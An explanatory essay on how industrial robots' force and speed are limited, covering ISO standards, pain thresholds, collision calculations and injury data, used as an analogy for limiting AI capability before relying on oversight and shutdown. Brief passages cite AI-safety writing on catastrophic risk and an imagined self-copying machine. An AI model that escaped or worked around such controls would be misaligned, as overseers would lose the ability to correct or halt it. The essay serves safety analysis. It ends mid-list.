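# Physical force limits on robots as an analogy for limiting AI capability

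## What does limiting a robot's force have to do with limiting an AI?

An industrial robot is a programmable mechanical arm that welds, paints, stacks or assembles things in a factory. There are two broad ways to keep one from injuring the people who work near it. One is to put a fence around it and fit an emergency stop, a button that halts the arm. Factories do this with an arm strong enough to lift an engine, because it could kill someone standing in its path. The other is to make the arm so light, slow and weak that it cannot hurt a person it bumps, so nobody has to watch it or reach a button in time.

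Many robots that share a space with people fall between those two. Engineers use power and force limiting to keep any contact between these robots and a person below set limits of force and pressure. Such robots usually work without a safety fence, according to *The new standards for industrial robots*, an IBF Solutions article by a member of one of the committees that deal with those standards.

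AI developers face a similar choice. They can build a very capable system and rely on people to watch it and switch it off if it misbehaves, or they can keep the system from ever being able to do serious harm. The record of force-limited robots is evidence for the second option only to the extent that an AI resembles a robot arm, and in some respects the resemblance is poor.

An AI's capability is what it can achieve when it or its user tries. A capability limit is any measure that makes the AI unable to do something, rather than unwilling or forbidden to do it. Oversight means people or other systems watching the AI's behaviour so they can correct it. Shutdown means halting the AI from outside, as an emergency stop halts a robot. People often call a very capable AI "powerful", which is confusing in a comparison with machines because capability has no unit like the watt. Engineers use watts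 to measure a robot's mechanical power, which is roughly the force it exerts multiplied by the speed at which it moves.

Robot safety standards already distinguish robots that are too weak to exert much force from robots that are restrained from exerting it. In 2025, ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, added a separate class for very weak robots. As Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025) explain in *New standards for industrial robots*, an arm belongs to this Class I only if it has at most 10 kg of moving mass, 250 mm/s of speed and 50 newtons of force when no safety function is restraining it. A strong arm does not qualify just because its software keeps it slow. By the same test, an AI model that could explain how to make a weapon, but declines because its developer trained it to, resembles the strong arm.

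### Remove the hazard, then guard, then warn

The weak arm is an example of inherently safe design, which means removing or reducing a hazard instead of adding a guard, alarm or stop against it. In the words of the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, hazards are "excluded rather than just enclosed". Hansson's *Safe Design* (2006) gives the example of engineers preferring fireproof materials to flammable ones that somebody has to keep cool.

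The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, turns this preference into a required order of steps. A manufacturer must first design the machine to eliminate hazards or, where that is impossible, to minimise risks. It must then take protective measures, such as guards, against the risks that remain. Last, it must warn users about any leftover risk and tell them what training or protective equipment they need. Emergency stops must be "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them". The regulation also bars any change to the limits of a machine's safety functions that could create danger, whether an operator makes the change or the machine generates it while learning.

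Much of this thinking comes from chemical plants. In 1977 Trevor Kletz, of the chemical company ICI, gave a lecture in England called "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". According to an article from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), the 1974 explosion at Flixborough inspired the lecture. Kletz asked whether plants really needed such large stocks of flammable and toxic material, or such high temperatures and pressures. According to a separate account, AIChE (2012), the usual practice had been to accept whatever stock the design called for and then manage the danger. Kletz wanted designers to treat a small stock as a goal in itself.

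Dennis Hendershot, a chemical engineer, later used a lawn mower to explain the resulting ranking. The second column below follows Hendershot (2004), in *Inherently Safer Design*, and the robot and AI columns extend his scheme.

| Kind of measure | Lawn mower | Robot arm | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherent: removes or shrinks the hazard | String trimmer in place of a spinning blade | Arm too weak to injure | Model unable to do the dangerous thing |
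| Passive: protects merely by being there | Deck that covers the blade | Fixed fence | Computer with no network connection |
| Active: detects trouble and responds | Switch that disengages the blade when the operator lets go | Automatic stop on contact | Monitoring software that halts the model |
| Procedural: depends on people | Steel-toed shoes and safety glasses | Training and warning signs | Staff who review the model's work |

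Oversight and shutdown fall in the bottom half of this table. An emergency stop arguably belongs in both of the last two rows, because it needs a working device and a person who triggers it. The general machinery standard ISO 12100, as quoted by the Finnish research institute VTT, defines an emergency stop as something a single human action sets off.

Hendershot's household example of hot tap water is closer to a force limit than the mower is. About 300 young children a day go to American emergency rooms because of hot tap water, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends a maximum of 125°F for water in the home. Limiting the temperature to a level chosen to prevent burns protects a child no matter who turns on the tap. Hendershot's ideal for this strategy is to have so little hazardous material or energy that an uncontrolled release of all of it would do no significant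 damage. Limiting a robot's force applies the same ideal to the energy of its moving parts.

He cautions, however, that the ranking only usually holds, that most real systems need several kinds of measure at once, and that a design is inherently safer only with respect to a particular hazard. Replacing a flammable, toxic solvent with high-pressure carbon dioxide removes the fire risk but introduces a hazard from the pressure. Similarly, a weak robot arm can still cut someone if it holds a sharp blade, which is one reason ISO's 2025 *Robotics* standard avoids the term "collaborative robot". According to the standard, engineers can validate only a collaborative application, which means judging the robot, tool, workpiece and task together to decide whether people can safely share the space.

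Kletz asked for less than his slogan suggests. He wanted a low stock of hazardous material to be one aim among several, and thought that designers who tried to reduce it would often succeed. He explicitly did not propose to ban plants with large stocks. He expected that alternatives would often be impossible, and that good design and operation could then keep the stock under control. Applied to AI, his argument supports limiting capability as one aim among several, but not banning highly capable systems.

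### How the idea reached writing on AI

Safety engineering ideas reached machine learning through a classification of safety principles. In *Principles of engineering safety*, Möller and Hansson (2008) collected 24 principles from the safety engineering literature and sorted them into four groups: inherently safe design, safety reserves (such as building a bridge to carry twice its expected load), safe fail (a system that stays safe when it breaks down) and procedural safeguards. They also stressed the difference between risk, where the odds are known, and uncertainty, where they are not.

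Kush Varshney, a researcher at IBM, applied the four groups to AI in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016), which defines safety as reducing both the risk and the uncertainty of harmful events. His example of inherently safe design is an airship without hydrogen. In AI, the hazard he wants to address is that a complex model can pick up accidental quirks of its training data and then fail when conditions change, not that it has some dangerous ability. He proposes using only models that people can interpret and excluding inputs that do not cause the outcome. He grants that this may reduce accuracy somewhat but thinks the lower uncertainty is worth it. He puts human intervention under safe fail, where a model that lacks confidence withholds its answer and hands the case to a person.

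The term "inherently safe" therefore entered machine learning with a meaning that has little to do with limiting what a system can do. A follow-up, *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016), keeps Varshney's meaning and specifies that explaining an opaque model after the fact does not count, because the explanation is not the rule that produces the predictions. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applies the same four groups to self-driving cars. It describes inherently safe AI as far off and goes straight to safe fail and safety margins. This is a reasonable way to use an order of preference, which requires designers to try the first option but lets them move on if it fails.

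The idea of safety through weakness appears more plainly in forum posts. *Safe AIs through engineering principles* proposes AIs "so limited that they are inherently safe". Its examples include nuclear reactors, whose designers make sure that even a meltdown cannot gather enough fuel for a nuclear explosion, and fuses, which trip well below the current that would melt the wiring. It also gives an imaginary example that fits AI rather well, a tiny robot that cannot copy itself out of control because it has too little memory to hold its own blueprint. The AIs it describes are narrow programs that score possible actions against a target people have chosen and then pick the best, whereas today's leading models are far more general.

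A reply under the post objects that an AI limited in this way would be safer but "proportionately less useful", and could not help stop others from building an unsafe one. The author answers that specialised systems could still multiply engineers' output. *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, another post, doubts that such tools would be safe. People with access to powerful AI can make large, irreversible changes without understanding them, and a system is not safe if its safety relies on a human asking the right questions. This seems right, and it matters for what counts as a limit, because an AI with no goals of its own may still make its user far more capable.

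More recent writers disagree about whether engineering has much to teach here. In *AI Scientists*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio asks whether people can build AIs that could have neither harmful goals "nor the agency to achieve them". The second half of that question is about limiting capability. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (2026), a physicist who spent six years at an engineering firm says he thinks that people who now try to write engineering-style specifications for advanced AI are wasting their time.

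None of these writers compares an AI with a force-limited robot, and such explicit comparisons are rare. This is a little surprising, because the robot is in one way the better analogy for an AI. Unlike a fuse or a tank of solvent, it has a controller that selects its next action. The controller can go wrong in ways that nobody foresaw, and the force limit exists so that people can stand next to the robot anyway.

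### The argument in four steps

Since nobody seems to have set the analogy out in full, what follows is a reconstruction from the engineering and the AI literature.

1. A bound on a robot's force caps the harm that the robot can do to a person it touches, whatever its controller does.
2. This has worked for robots.
3. Developers or governments can bound the capability of an AI system in a comparable way.
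4. So limiting capability should come before oversight and shutdown.

For an arm built to be weak, Step 1 is close to plain physics. No bug, faulty sensor or intruder can make the motors produce more force than they are capable of. But IBF Solutions expects the vast majority of robots to be too strong for this class, and EU-OSHA, the European Union's workplace-safety agency, notes that power and force limiting mostly needs a contact to trigger a stop. The cap then depends on a safety function, which is a part of the control system whose failure would raise the risk. Engineers therefore build it to a stated level of reliability. For these robots, "whatever its controller does" has to become "whatever the rest of its controller does", which is a weaker but still useful claim.

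Step 2 depends on evidence from a restricted setting. ISO's standard covers workplaces that exclude the public and admit only working adults. It does not apply to consumer products, medical robots or military robots. Many AI systems, by contrast, are open to anyone with an internet connection, including people who want to use them to do harm.

The argument depends mostly on step 3. A force limit acts on the robot's body and not its controller, so the weakest arm in the factory could run the most capable software. With an AI, people worry about the software. A limit could apply to the model itself, so that it knows or can do less, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom called "stunting". Or it could apply to the AI's reach, meaning the tools, permissions, money and machines it can act through. Limiting reach looks more like limiting force, since it restrains what the controller is connected to.

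The word "before" in step 4 means that one measure comes first, not that it replaces the others. A manufacturer that starts with inherently safe design must still work through the rest of the list, and even a force-limited robot must have an emergency stop. Hansson draws the same lesson from the *Titanic*, whose builders trusted its watertight compartments and supplied lifeboats for only about half the people on board. If the analogy succeeds, it supports limiting capability first and keeping oversight and shutdown as backups.

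The argument faces three objections. The first two concern step 3 and its costs, and the third concerns what a limit could achieve even if it worked. First, force begins to hurt at a certain level, but cognition has no obvious ceiling or point at which it becomes dangerous. *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect catastrophe from advanced AI, concedes only that theoretical upper bounds exist and "seem very high". Second, AI becomes more useful as it becomes more capable, so a limit may remove what people wanted from it, much as (in AIChE's example) nobody can make gasoline that does not burn. Third, a weak robot arm keeps its own workplace safe, but a company that limits its AI is still exposed to the AI of competitors that don't.

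## How is a robot's force limited in practice?

Engineers first need to know how much force each part of the human body can take, and then how fast a particular robot arm can move without exceeding it. They also need a way to hold the arm to that speed when other things go wrong. The method they choose determines how much of the safety depends on physics and how much on software.

### From pain to a force limit

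A biomechanical limit is the largest force or pressure allowed on a given part of the body. Most of the limits in use come from German research. *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), lists them and explains their origin. ISO adopted the same values in its 2016 technical specification on robots that share a workspace with people.

The pressure limits come from an experiment at the University of Mainz. Researchers pressed a probe against 29 points on the bodies of 100 adults and recorded the pressure at which each point began to hurt. According to Ferraro and colleagues, the probe had a flat metal face of 1.4 cm² with rounded edges. For each point, DGUV used the third quartile of the results, meaning that three quarters of the volunteers had pain thresholds at or below that value. Taken literally, a contact exactly at the limit would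 have begun to hurt about three quarters of them.

The force limits come from a separate review of 180 publications by DGUV's institute for occupational safety. It looked for forces that cause only injuries below the lowest grade of the Abbreviated Injury Scale, a standard ranking of injuries by severity. Engineers have to respect both the force and the pressure limits. The pressure limit matters most for sharp edges, which concentrate even a small force. The force limit is still needed for a padded arm, which could damage deeper tissue or knock someone over even when it spreads its force so widely that the pressure is negligible.

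The table gives DGUV's values for some regions of the body. Pressure thresholds vary from point to point, so the table shows a range where DGUV lists more than one value.

| Body region | Sustained pressure (N/cm²) | Sustained force (N) | Force in a brief, free impact (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 110–130 | 130 | no higher value |
| Face | 110 | 65 | no higher value |
| Neck | 140–210 | 150 | 300 |
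| Chest | 120–170 | 140 | 280 |
| Abdomen | 140 | 110 | 220 |
| Lower arm and wrist | 180–190 | 160 | 320 |
| Hand and fingers | 190–300 | 140 | 280 |
| Thigh and knee | 220–250 | 220 | 440 |

The hand's sustained limit of 140 N is roughly the weight of a 14 kg object resting on it. Most parts of the body can tolerate twice their sustained limit in a brief impact, but DGUV does not allow the higher limit for the head. It says the workplace should be laid out to prevent any contact with the head, even under foreseeable misuse of the robot. Where that is impossible, such contact should be minimized and measured. The robot must never touch the eyes or larynx.

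Earlier rules were cruder. ISO's *Robots for industrial environments* (2006) introduced criteria for robots that work directly with people, and engineers usually cite that edition for two fixed caps, 80 W of mechanical power and 150 N of static force. Neither cap fits the body well. A force of 150 N is more than twice today's limit for the face but well under the limit for the thigh. Because mechanical power is force multiplied by speed, an arm moving at 0.25 m/s could push with 320 N before it reached 80 W. A table of limits for each body region is harder to apply, but each limit is related to the harm it should prevent.

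The doubling for brief impacts rests on older studies, which suggested a factor of at least two and usually more. DGUV judged its values "sufficiently conservative" but was already planning further research. ISO, which adopted them in its technical specification *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), expected them to change in later editions. DGUV has since run impact tests with the Fraunhofer Institute for Factory Operation and Automation. According to DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, the estimated factors can now be checked against measurements from these tests. Even so, ISO carried the 2016 limits into its 2025 standard unchanged (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, 2026).

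Other pain studies give some reason for caution about the Mainz limits. Han and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, also tested 29 points, on 40 volunteers. Pain began at 53 to 148 N/cm² at joint, muscle and nerve sites, whereas the Mainz limits are 160 N/cm² for the shoulder joint and 180 N/cm² for the arm nerve. Differences in probes, volunteers and statistics could explain much of the gap. Park, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, tested actual collisions instead of slow pressing, but only on 90 Korean men and at 15 points.

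Researchers also disagree about whether pain is the right thing to measure. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, object that pain thresholds do not show how badly a robot could injure someone, which is what a risk assessment needs to establish. Zanella and colleagues reply, in effect, that there is little good data on mild injuries, because researchers have mostly studied corpses, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents. Pain starts before injury does, so a robot that stays below the pain threshold should also stay below the injury threshold. This seems a good enough reason to use pain, since a limit set somewhat too high would probably cause soreness rather than a broken arm.

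### Clamped or free

The 2016 specification distinguishes two kinds of contact. In clamping, which ISO calls quasi-static contact, the robot can trap a body part against something else, such as a table. The typical example is a hand caught in a gripper. In a free impact, or transient contact, the person can recoil, typically after a passing robot arm bumps their elbow.

The distinction is not always clear, because it depends on both whether the person can get away and how long the force lasts. Many modern robots back off as soon as they detect a collision, so a robot might pin a hand against a table but release it within a fraction of a second. Kirschner and colleagues found that practitioners could read the specification either way in this case, and cite a white paper from TÜV Austria, a testing company, under which it would count as a free impact.

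Engineers usually handle this in measurements by splitting the contact in time. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) gives the limits for a clamped hand as 280 N during the first half second and 140 N after that. A hand that is trapped only briefly therefore has a force limit, but engineers need a model of the collision to work out how fast the robot may be moving when it makes contact.

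### From a force to a speed

Zanella and colleagues derive the robot's speed limit by treating the arm and the body part as two blocks sliding on ice, with a spring between them that stands for skin and muscle. The arm's block has mass M, the arm's effective mass, which is the share of its mass that takes part in the collision. The body part has effective mass m and starts at rest. The spring has stiffness k, so squeezing it by a distance x takes a force of kx.

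1. The arm arrives at speed v. The spring slows it down and pushes the body part away until both move at the same speed. At that moment the spring is at its tightest, and the force on the person is at its peak.
2. The collision does not change the total momentum, so the shared speed is Mv/(M + m).
3. The arm started with a kinetic energy of ½Mv². At the shared speed, the two blocks together have ½M²v²/(M + m). The difference is ½μv², where 1/μ = 1/M + 1/m.
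4. The missing energy is in the spring. A spring that pushes with force F stores an energy of F²/(2k).
5. Setting the two energies equal and solving for speed gives **v = F/√(kμ)**. If F is the biomechanical limit, v is the fastest that the robot may move.

A forearm, for example, has a limit of 320 N in a free impact, a stiffness of 40 N/mm (40,000 N/m) and an effective mass of 2 kg. The effective mass is higher than a real forearm's weight of about 1.4 kg because the upper arm and shoulder also recoil. If the robot's effective mass is 10 kg, μ is 1.67 kg and the speed limit is about 1.24 m/s, a slow walking pace. At that speed the forearm absorbs 1.28 joules, about the energy of a one-litre bottle of water that falls 13 cm.

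At that speed the arm has 7.7 joules of kinetic energy, six times what the forearm absorbs. The rest remains as motion of the arm and the forearm, because the forearm is free to move away. If the forearm is clamped, all of the energy goes into the tissue. A clamped body part counts as infinitely heavy in the formula, so μ becomes the robot's whole 10 kg. The speed limit then falls to 0.51 m/s, or to 0.25 m/s if the designer uses the sustained limit of 160 N. The same calculation gives still lower speeds for a clamped hand or face, using DGUV's stiffness of 75 N/mm for both.

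| Body part hit by an arm of 10 kg effective mass | Force allowed (N) | Fastest speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Forearm, free | 320 | 1.24 |
| Forearm, clamped, brief limit | 320 | 0.51 |
| Forearm, clamped, sustained limit | 160 | 0.25 |
| Hand, clamped, sustained limit | 140 | 0.16 |
| Face, clamped | 65 | 0.08 |

The formula also shows when a lighter robot helps. Halving the robot's effective mass to 5 kg raises the limit for a free forearm only from 1.24 to 1.34 m/s. Even an infinitely heavy arm could move at 1.13 m/s, because in a free impact the forearm's small mass matters most. With the forearm clamped, halving the robot's mass raises the limit by about 40%. Building light arms therefore protects people mainly when they cannot get out of the way. (A very heavy arm would still have plenty of energy left after the impact, and Zanella and colleagues warn that this energy can cause further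 movement and acceleration.)

Zanella and colleagues read the 2016 specification as lowering the allowed force for clamping but leaving the masses in the formula unchanged. For the forearm above, this would give an allowed speed of 0.62 m/s. In this model, a robot arm that hit a truly immobile forearm at that speed would reach about 390 N, which is above even the brief limit. Kirschner and colleagues find no formula for clamping in the specification, so the engineer would have to measure. On either reading, an engineer who trusts the formula without considering what is behind the person's arm will set the robot too fast.

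A simple speed limit has the same weakness. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) reports that the final draft of ISO's new standard counts any contact as safe if the robot moves at less than 0.25 m/s. The paper argues that such simple measures don't formally guarantee safety for every robot, and the last two rows of the table suggest why.

### Does the formula match real robots?

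Kirschner and colleagues tested the formula on four commercial arms, made by KUKA, Techman, Universal Robots and Franka Emika. They set each arm to the speed at which the formula predicted a force of 280 N, then recorded the peak force with a fixed measuring device in place of a clamped hand.

The results were poor. With the hand treated as immobile, the formula allowed speeds of 0.28 to 0.40 m/s, and the measured forces ranged from 228 to 427 N. At the same speed, the Techman arm produced 427 N at one position and 292 N at another 20 cm further out. Treating the trapped hand as free to move would have allowed about 1.25 m/s, but the researchers did not test that speed because they expected the force to exceed the 500 N that their device could take.

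Part of the problem is the robot's effective mass. Under ISO's rule, this is half the mass of the moving parts plus the load, but the true value depends on the arm's posture and the direction of the impact. For the Franka arm, the ISO rule gives about 5.5 kg, while a detailed calculation gave 2.9 kg. The prediction was still wrong with the lower mass, which allowed a higher speed and so raised the measured force to 413 N. Kirschner and colleagues think that an accurate model would also have to include how sensitively the robot detects contact and how far it travels while braking, both of which depend on its sensors and controller.

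For contact with a person's back, the formula mostly erred in the other direction and predicted more force than the arms produced. It still can't guarantee safety. DGUV's guide tells engineers to measure the forces and pressures in the contacts they expect, unless they already have suitable experience or simulations. If either exceeds its limit, they must slow the robot, lower its force setting or redesign the parts. Kirschner and colleagues estimate that checking three contact points and two body parts takes more than five hours, and engineers have to repeat the checks whenever the task changes.

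### What holds the arm to its limit

The two-block model describes only the initial impact. It leaves out the motors, which keep pushing until something stops them. Engineers therefore have to limit both the arm's speed at impact and how hard it pushes afterwards.

Some measures are passive, such as light links, rounded edges, padding and soft grippers. They have no program that could fail, though they can wear out. Shape matters a great deal when pressure is a tighter limit than force. Zanella and colleagues calculate that doubling the contact area from 1 to 2 cm² doubles the speed that the pressure limit allows. The gain ends once force becomes the tighter limit. Padding cannot make up for a heavy load, and DGUV considers large, angular and heavy workpieces unsuitable for this kind of work.

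The rest is active. DGUV expects most force-limited robots to monitor three quantities:

- **Torque or force**, so that the robot stops when it pushes too hard. Some robots estimate the force of a contact from unexpected changes in motor current.
- **Speed**, because the robot needs time to react and keeps moving in the meantime.
- **Position**, so that the arm stays out of places where it could reach someone's head or neck.

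Force monitoring alone would not be enough. As *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* notes, stopping the robot after it detects contact mainly reduces the sustained force that follows the first impact. The first peak depends mostly on how fast the arm was already moving. In *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces*, low speed was enough to keep a conventional industrial arm below the hand's 280 N limit, even though the arm failed to detect the collision. These impacts were at 0.2 to 0.7 m/s, and the hand was free to move.

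A speed limit set in ordinary programming does not count as a safety control, because a bug or a later edit could make the arm move faster. DGUV therefore tells engineers to switch off every limit that is not a safety function before measuring contact forces, or else to assume the worst speed and force the robot could reach without those limits. DGUV's guide requires safety functions to meet performance level d, the second highest of five reliability levels, with a category 3 control architecture, in which no single fault may disable the function. The 2025 standard also accepts other designs at level d if dangerous failures are rare enough. Ferraro and colleagues give the threshold as 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, or about one in 260 years of continuous running.

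The new standard no longer requires the same level for every safety function. According to IBF Solutions, the default is level d for the function that keeps a robot at reduced speed and level c for the emergency stop, although designers may choose other levels if they carry out a fuller risk assessment. By default, then, the automatic speed limit has to be more reliable than the button people press when they see trouble, which fits the emergency stop's role as a backup.

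People can also change the settings. A new job may need different limits on the robot's speed, force and working area. DGUV says nobody should be able to alter these limits in a way that creates a hazard, but accepts that users of nearly all such robots must be able to adjust them. The exception it names is miniature robots with an inherently safe design. The 2016 specification calls for a password or something similar, and for a unique identifier, such as a checksum, that reveals any change to the settings. DGUV also recommends yearly inspections, because worn brakes, new parts or a changed program can alter how hard a robot hits someone.

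Software has become more prominent in the rules. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218 and finds that the newer one adds a safety function for monitoring speed and provisions for software-based and dynamic limits on motion. The new provisions replace an older one for "soft" limits on a robot's joints and working space, so the idea of limiting motion through software is not new.

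Researchers are also writing controllers that limit energy. Zanella and colleagues describe a "virtual energy tank", a software record of how much energy the controller may still put into the arm. Each movement reduces the amount left, and when the tank is empty, the controller can't add more. The method works even with a controller that learns by trial and error, because engineers set the size of the tank and the controller has to work within it. It has two weaknesses. If engineers fill the tank generously to make sure the robot can finish its task, the limit may never take effect. An arm can also release a modest amount of energy dangerously quickly, so engineers need to limit its power as well.

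Power and force limiting therefore relies on both physics and computer control. The human body sets the biomechanical limit, and the peak force follows from mass, speed and stiffness, but for most robots a computer keeps the speed and the push low enough. ISO's 2016 specification reflects this by ranking inherently safe design first and listing "limiting forces" and "limiting speed" in the second group, next to stopping the robot. In ISO's terms, a force limit that depends on monitoring is thus a protective measure against a hazard that is still there.

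### Arms that are weak without software

The very weak robots of Class I are the exception, with thresholds of 10 kg, 250 mm/s and 50 N. Ferraro and colleagues explain the choice of 50 N, which is below the pain limit for every part of the body in the Mainz study. A force of 50 N on the smallest contact area that the test assumes, 0.5 cm², produces a pressure of 100 N/cm², which is also below the lowest Mainz pressure limit of 110 N/cm². Testers have to measure the force both downwards and sideways.

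All other industrial robots belong to Class II and need the more reliable controls. For a Class I robot, the standard accepts safety functions at performance level b, which a manufacturer can reach with a single control channel that is not monitored for faults. The requirement is lower because a Class I arm cannot exceed 250 mm/s even if its speed control fails, whereas a Class II arm may then move several times faster than is safe for a person. Since 7 September 2026, manufacturers in the European Union who follow the new standards can presume that they meet the Machinery Directive safety requirements those standards cover.

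The cheaper controls can become a problem once somebody attaches a tool. Ferraro and colleagues give the example of a robot whose stop function has level b, fitted with a gripper whose stop function has level c. If both have to work for the system to stop safely, the combination reaches level b at best. A company that wants to use a weak arm for a dangerous job, such as welding, may have to add better external controls. The tool can also invalidate the pressure calculation, because 50 N applied through the tip of a needle produces a pressure far above 100 N/cm².

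On the reading that Ferraro and colleagues find reasonable, the 50 N threshold has a further gap, because it covers how hard an arm can squeeze but not how hard it hits. The two-block model can be used to estimate roughly how hard the heaviest and fastest arm that Class I allows would hit. Under ISO's rule, the arm's 10 kg of moving parts count as an effective mass of 5 kg. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) gives the effective mass of a head as 4.4 kg, a figure taken from the specification. At 250 mm/s, the model predicts a force of about 105 N on the face, where the limit is 65 N. The same arm would hit a free forearm with only about 60 N, less than a fifth of what is allowed there. A blow of 105 N would probably cause more pain than injury. But the estimate suggests that an arm's physical limits alone keep contact below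 the pain limits only for the weakest arms, and then only if the arm holds nothing sharp and stays away from the face.

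## Have force limits made robots safer?

Force limits have probably made robots safer, but nobody seems to have shown it with injury data. A convincing study would compare injuries per hour worked beside force-limited robots with the same rate for fenced robots. No published study appears to do this, and researchers have instead counted injuries from workplace robots of all kinds.

### Twenty years of claims in Ohio

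The largest set of robot injury claims studied comes from Ohio, where a state-run insurer covers about two thirds of workers. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, searched the insurer's records for words such as "robot" and "cobot". They read the 2,399 matching claims and kept the 1,076 that involved a robot. About 85% were medical-only claims, in which the worker missed no more than a week of work. Over the 20 years, the yearly number of claims fell by 51%, and claims for longer absences fell by 61%.

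Suresh and colleagues think that robot safety standards may deserve some of the credit. They also classified 75.7% of the claims as "collaborative", but the data don't show that most of the claimants worked with force-limited robots or that such robots became much safer.

The label "collaborative" describes the job more than the robot. Reviewers worked from accident descriptions of one to three sentences. They applied the label to shared tasks such as assembly, material handling, inspection and welding, which people also do with ordinary robots. Robots sold as collaborative were too rare to account for so many claims. They made up only around 3% of installed robots in 2015, according to *Taking control*, a report on robots and risk. If they had caused three quarters of the claims, each would have caused roughly 100 times as many as an ordinary robot.

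The timing also counts against force limits as the cause of the decline. ISO published its force limits in 2016, so 15 of the 20 years came before them. Suresh and colleagues also point to the more general robot standards of 2006 and 2011, but those cover guards and stops as well as contact. Even if standards caused the decline, most of it may be due to better fences.

The study also did not count robots or the hours people spent near them, and Suresh and colleagues could not calculate injury rates because they lacked reliable employee numbers for some employers. These gaps could hide an improvement in safety or exaggerate one. Yearly installations of industrial robots worldwide grew from about 50,000 in 1993 to 400,000 in 2017. If installations in Ohio grew at a similar rate, claims per robot fell by much more than half. But if fewer people in Ohio worked near robots by 2020, claims could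 have fallen without any robot becoming safer.

The Ohio data are more useful for learning how people get hurt.

| What happened | Claims | Share of claims | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with objects or equipment | 623 | 57.9% | 41.3% |
| Overexertion and similar strains | 222 | 20.6% | 27.1% |
| Falls, slips and trips | 114 | 10.6% | 29.5% |
| Exposure to harmful substances or environments | 93 | 8.6% | 0.9% |
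| Everything else, including unknown | 24 | 2.2% | 1.3% |

Force limits mainly address contact injuries, which account for less than half of the cost. A weaker robot arm would not prevent a back strain from loading parts into the robot. In 202 of the claims the robot had no power, so its motors could not have pushed anyone. Six claims for permanent total disability made up about half of the $8.3 million total, and with so few such severe cases, any effect of force limits on them would be hard to detect.

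### Severe injuries and deaths

National records are a better source on serious injuries. American employers must report any work injury that leads to a hospital stay, an amputation or the loss of an eye. They must also report deaths, but the regulator, OSHA, tracks those separately (*Summary of Severe Injury Reports*). *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) found 77 robot accidents among the severe injury reports from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, and the main injuries were severed fingers and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, mostly breaking legs and feet.

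Force limits should prevent many of these injuries. A robot that stayed within the hand's sustained limit of 140 N would be unlikely to take off a finger unless it had a sharp edge or held something sharp. But Suresh and colleagues point out that the study does not examine robot types in detail, so it is unclear whether any of the 77 accidents involved force-limited robots whose limits failed.

Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, counted 41 deaths and thinks the keyword search probably missed some. Most seem to have involved traditional industrial robots. In 78% of cases, a robot moving under its own power made direct contact with the person. In at least 59%, somebody was doing maintenance on the robot, often clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault.

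Deaths stayed between one and two a year throughout, while the number of robots grew. This suggests that the risk per robot fell. Force limits can't explain much of that, because ISO published them in 2016 and the data stop in 2017.

The deaths are evidence about fences. A fence protects people only while they stay outside it, and maintenance workers have to go in. An arm built to be weak would still be weak during repairs, so there is reason to expect it would save lives. But this assumes that a weak arm could have done the job. Six of the 41 people died in accidents with robots that serve die-casting or injection-moulding machines, and a factory may not be able to replace those robots with arms too weak to hurt anyone.

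### Why there are no better numbers

In 2019 the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) said that there were no standard codes for robot injuries, which made it hard to work out how often they happen (quoted in Claims Journal, 2019). Without a code, researchers have to search accident descriptions for keywords, and they can miss accidents whose descriptions don't mention a robot.

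*Taking control* gives another reason for the lack of data, quoting an interviewee who said there were "simply not enough cobots in the market to get accident statistics". That reason is weaker now, because the research firm Omdia puts worldwide shipments of collaborative robots at nearly 150,000 in 2025, according to Manufacturing Dive.

Suresh and colleagues suggest that injury reports could include the robot's model number. This would be inexpensive and would let researchers separate models with force limiting from the rest. They would still need to know whether the owner was using the limits when the injury happened, since a company can also fence off such an arm and run it faster.

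For now, the case for force limits rests on physics, pain studies and contact measurements. It is fairly strong for the contacts engineers have measured and much weaker for everything else.

### A weak robot with a knife

In 2016, the year ISO published the limits, Roberta Nelson Shea told a robot safety conference in Cincinnati that people should not share space with a robot that handles a knife, even if the robot is "wimpy" or has power and force limiting. "It should be properly guarded," she said, as reported in Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* (2016). Her view is more convincing because she was in charge of technical compliance at Universal Robots, which makes force-limited arms and would presumably have preferred the opposite answer.

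Arithmetic supports her. Suppose a rather dull blade has an edge 0.1 mm wide and presses on 2 cm of skin. The contact area is 0.02 cm², so a force of 140 N produces a pressure of 7,000 N/cm². The highest sustained pressure limit for any part of the hand is 300 N/cm². The robot would meet the force limit but exceed the pressure limit more than twentyfold.

*A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* reports that researchers at the German Aerospace Center used a lightweight KUKA arm to test sharp tools, including a knife, a screwdriver and a needle, on soft materials such as lamb tissue and artificial skin. The tools went deep into the soft tissue when collision detection was switched off.

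Other hazards have even less to do with how hard the arm pushes:

- **Heat.** A hot part burns at the lightest touch. The Ohio claims included 36 diagnoses of burns and 23 of a foreign body in the eye, and welders and similar metalworkers filed more claims than any other occupation.
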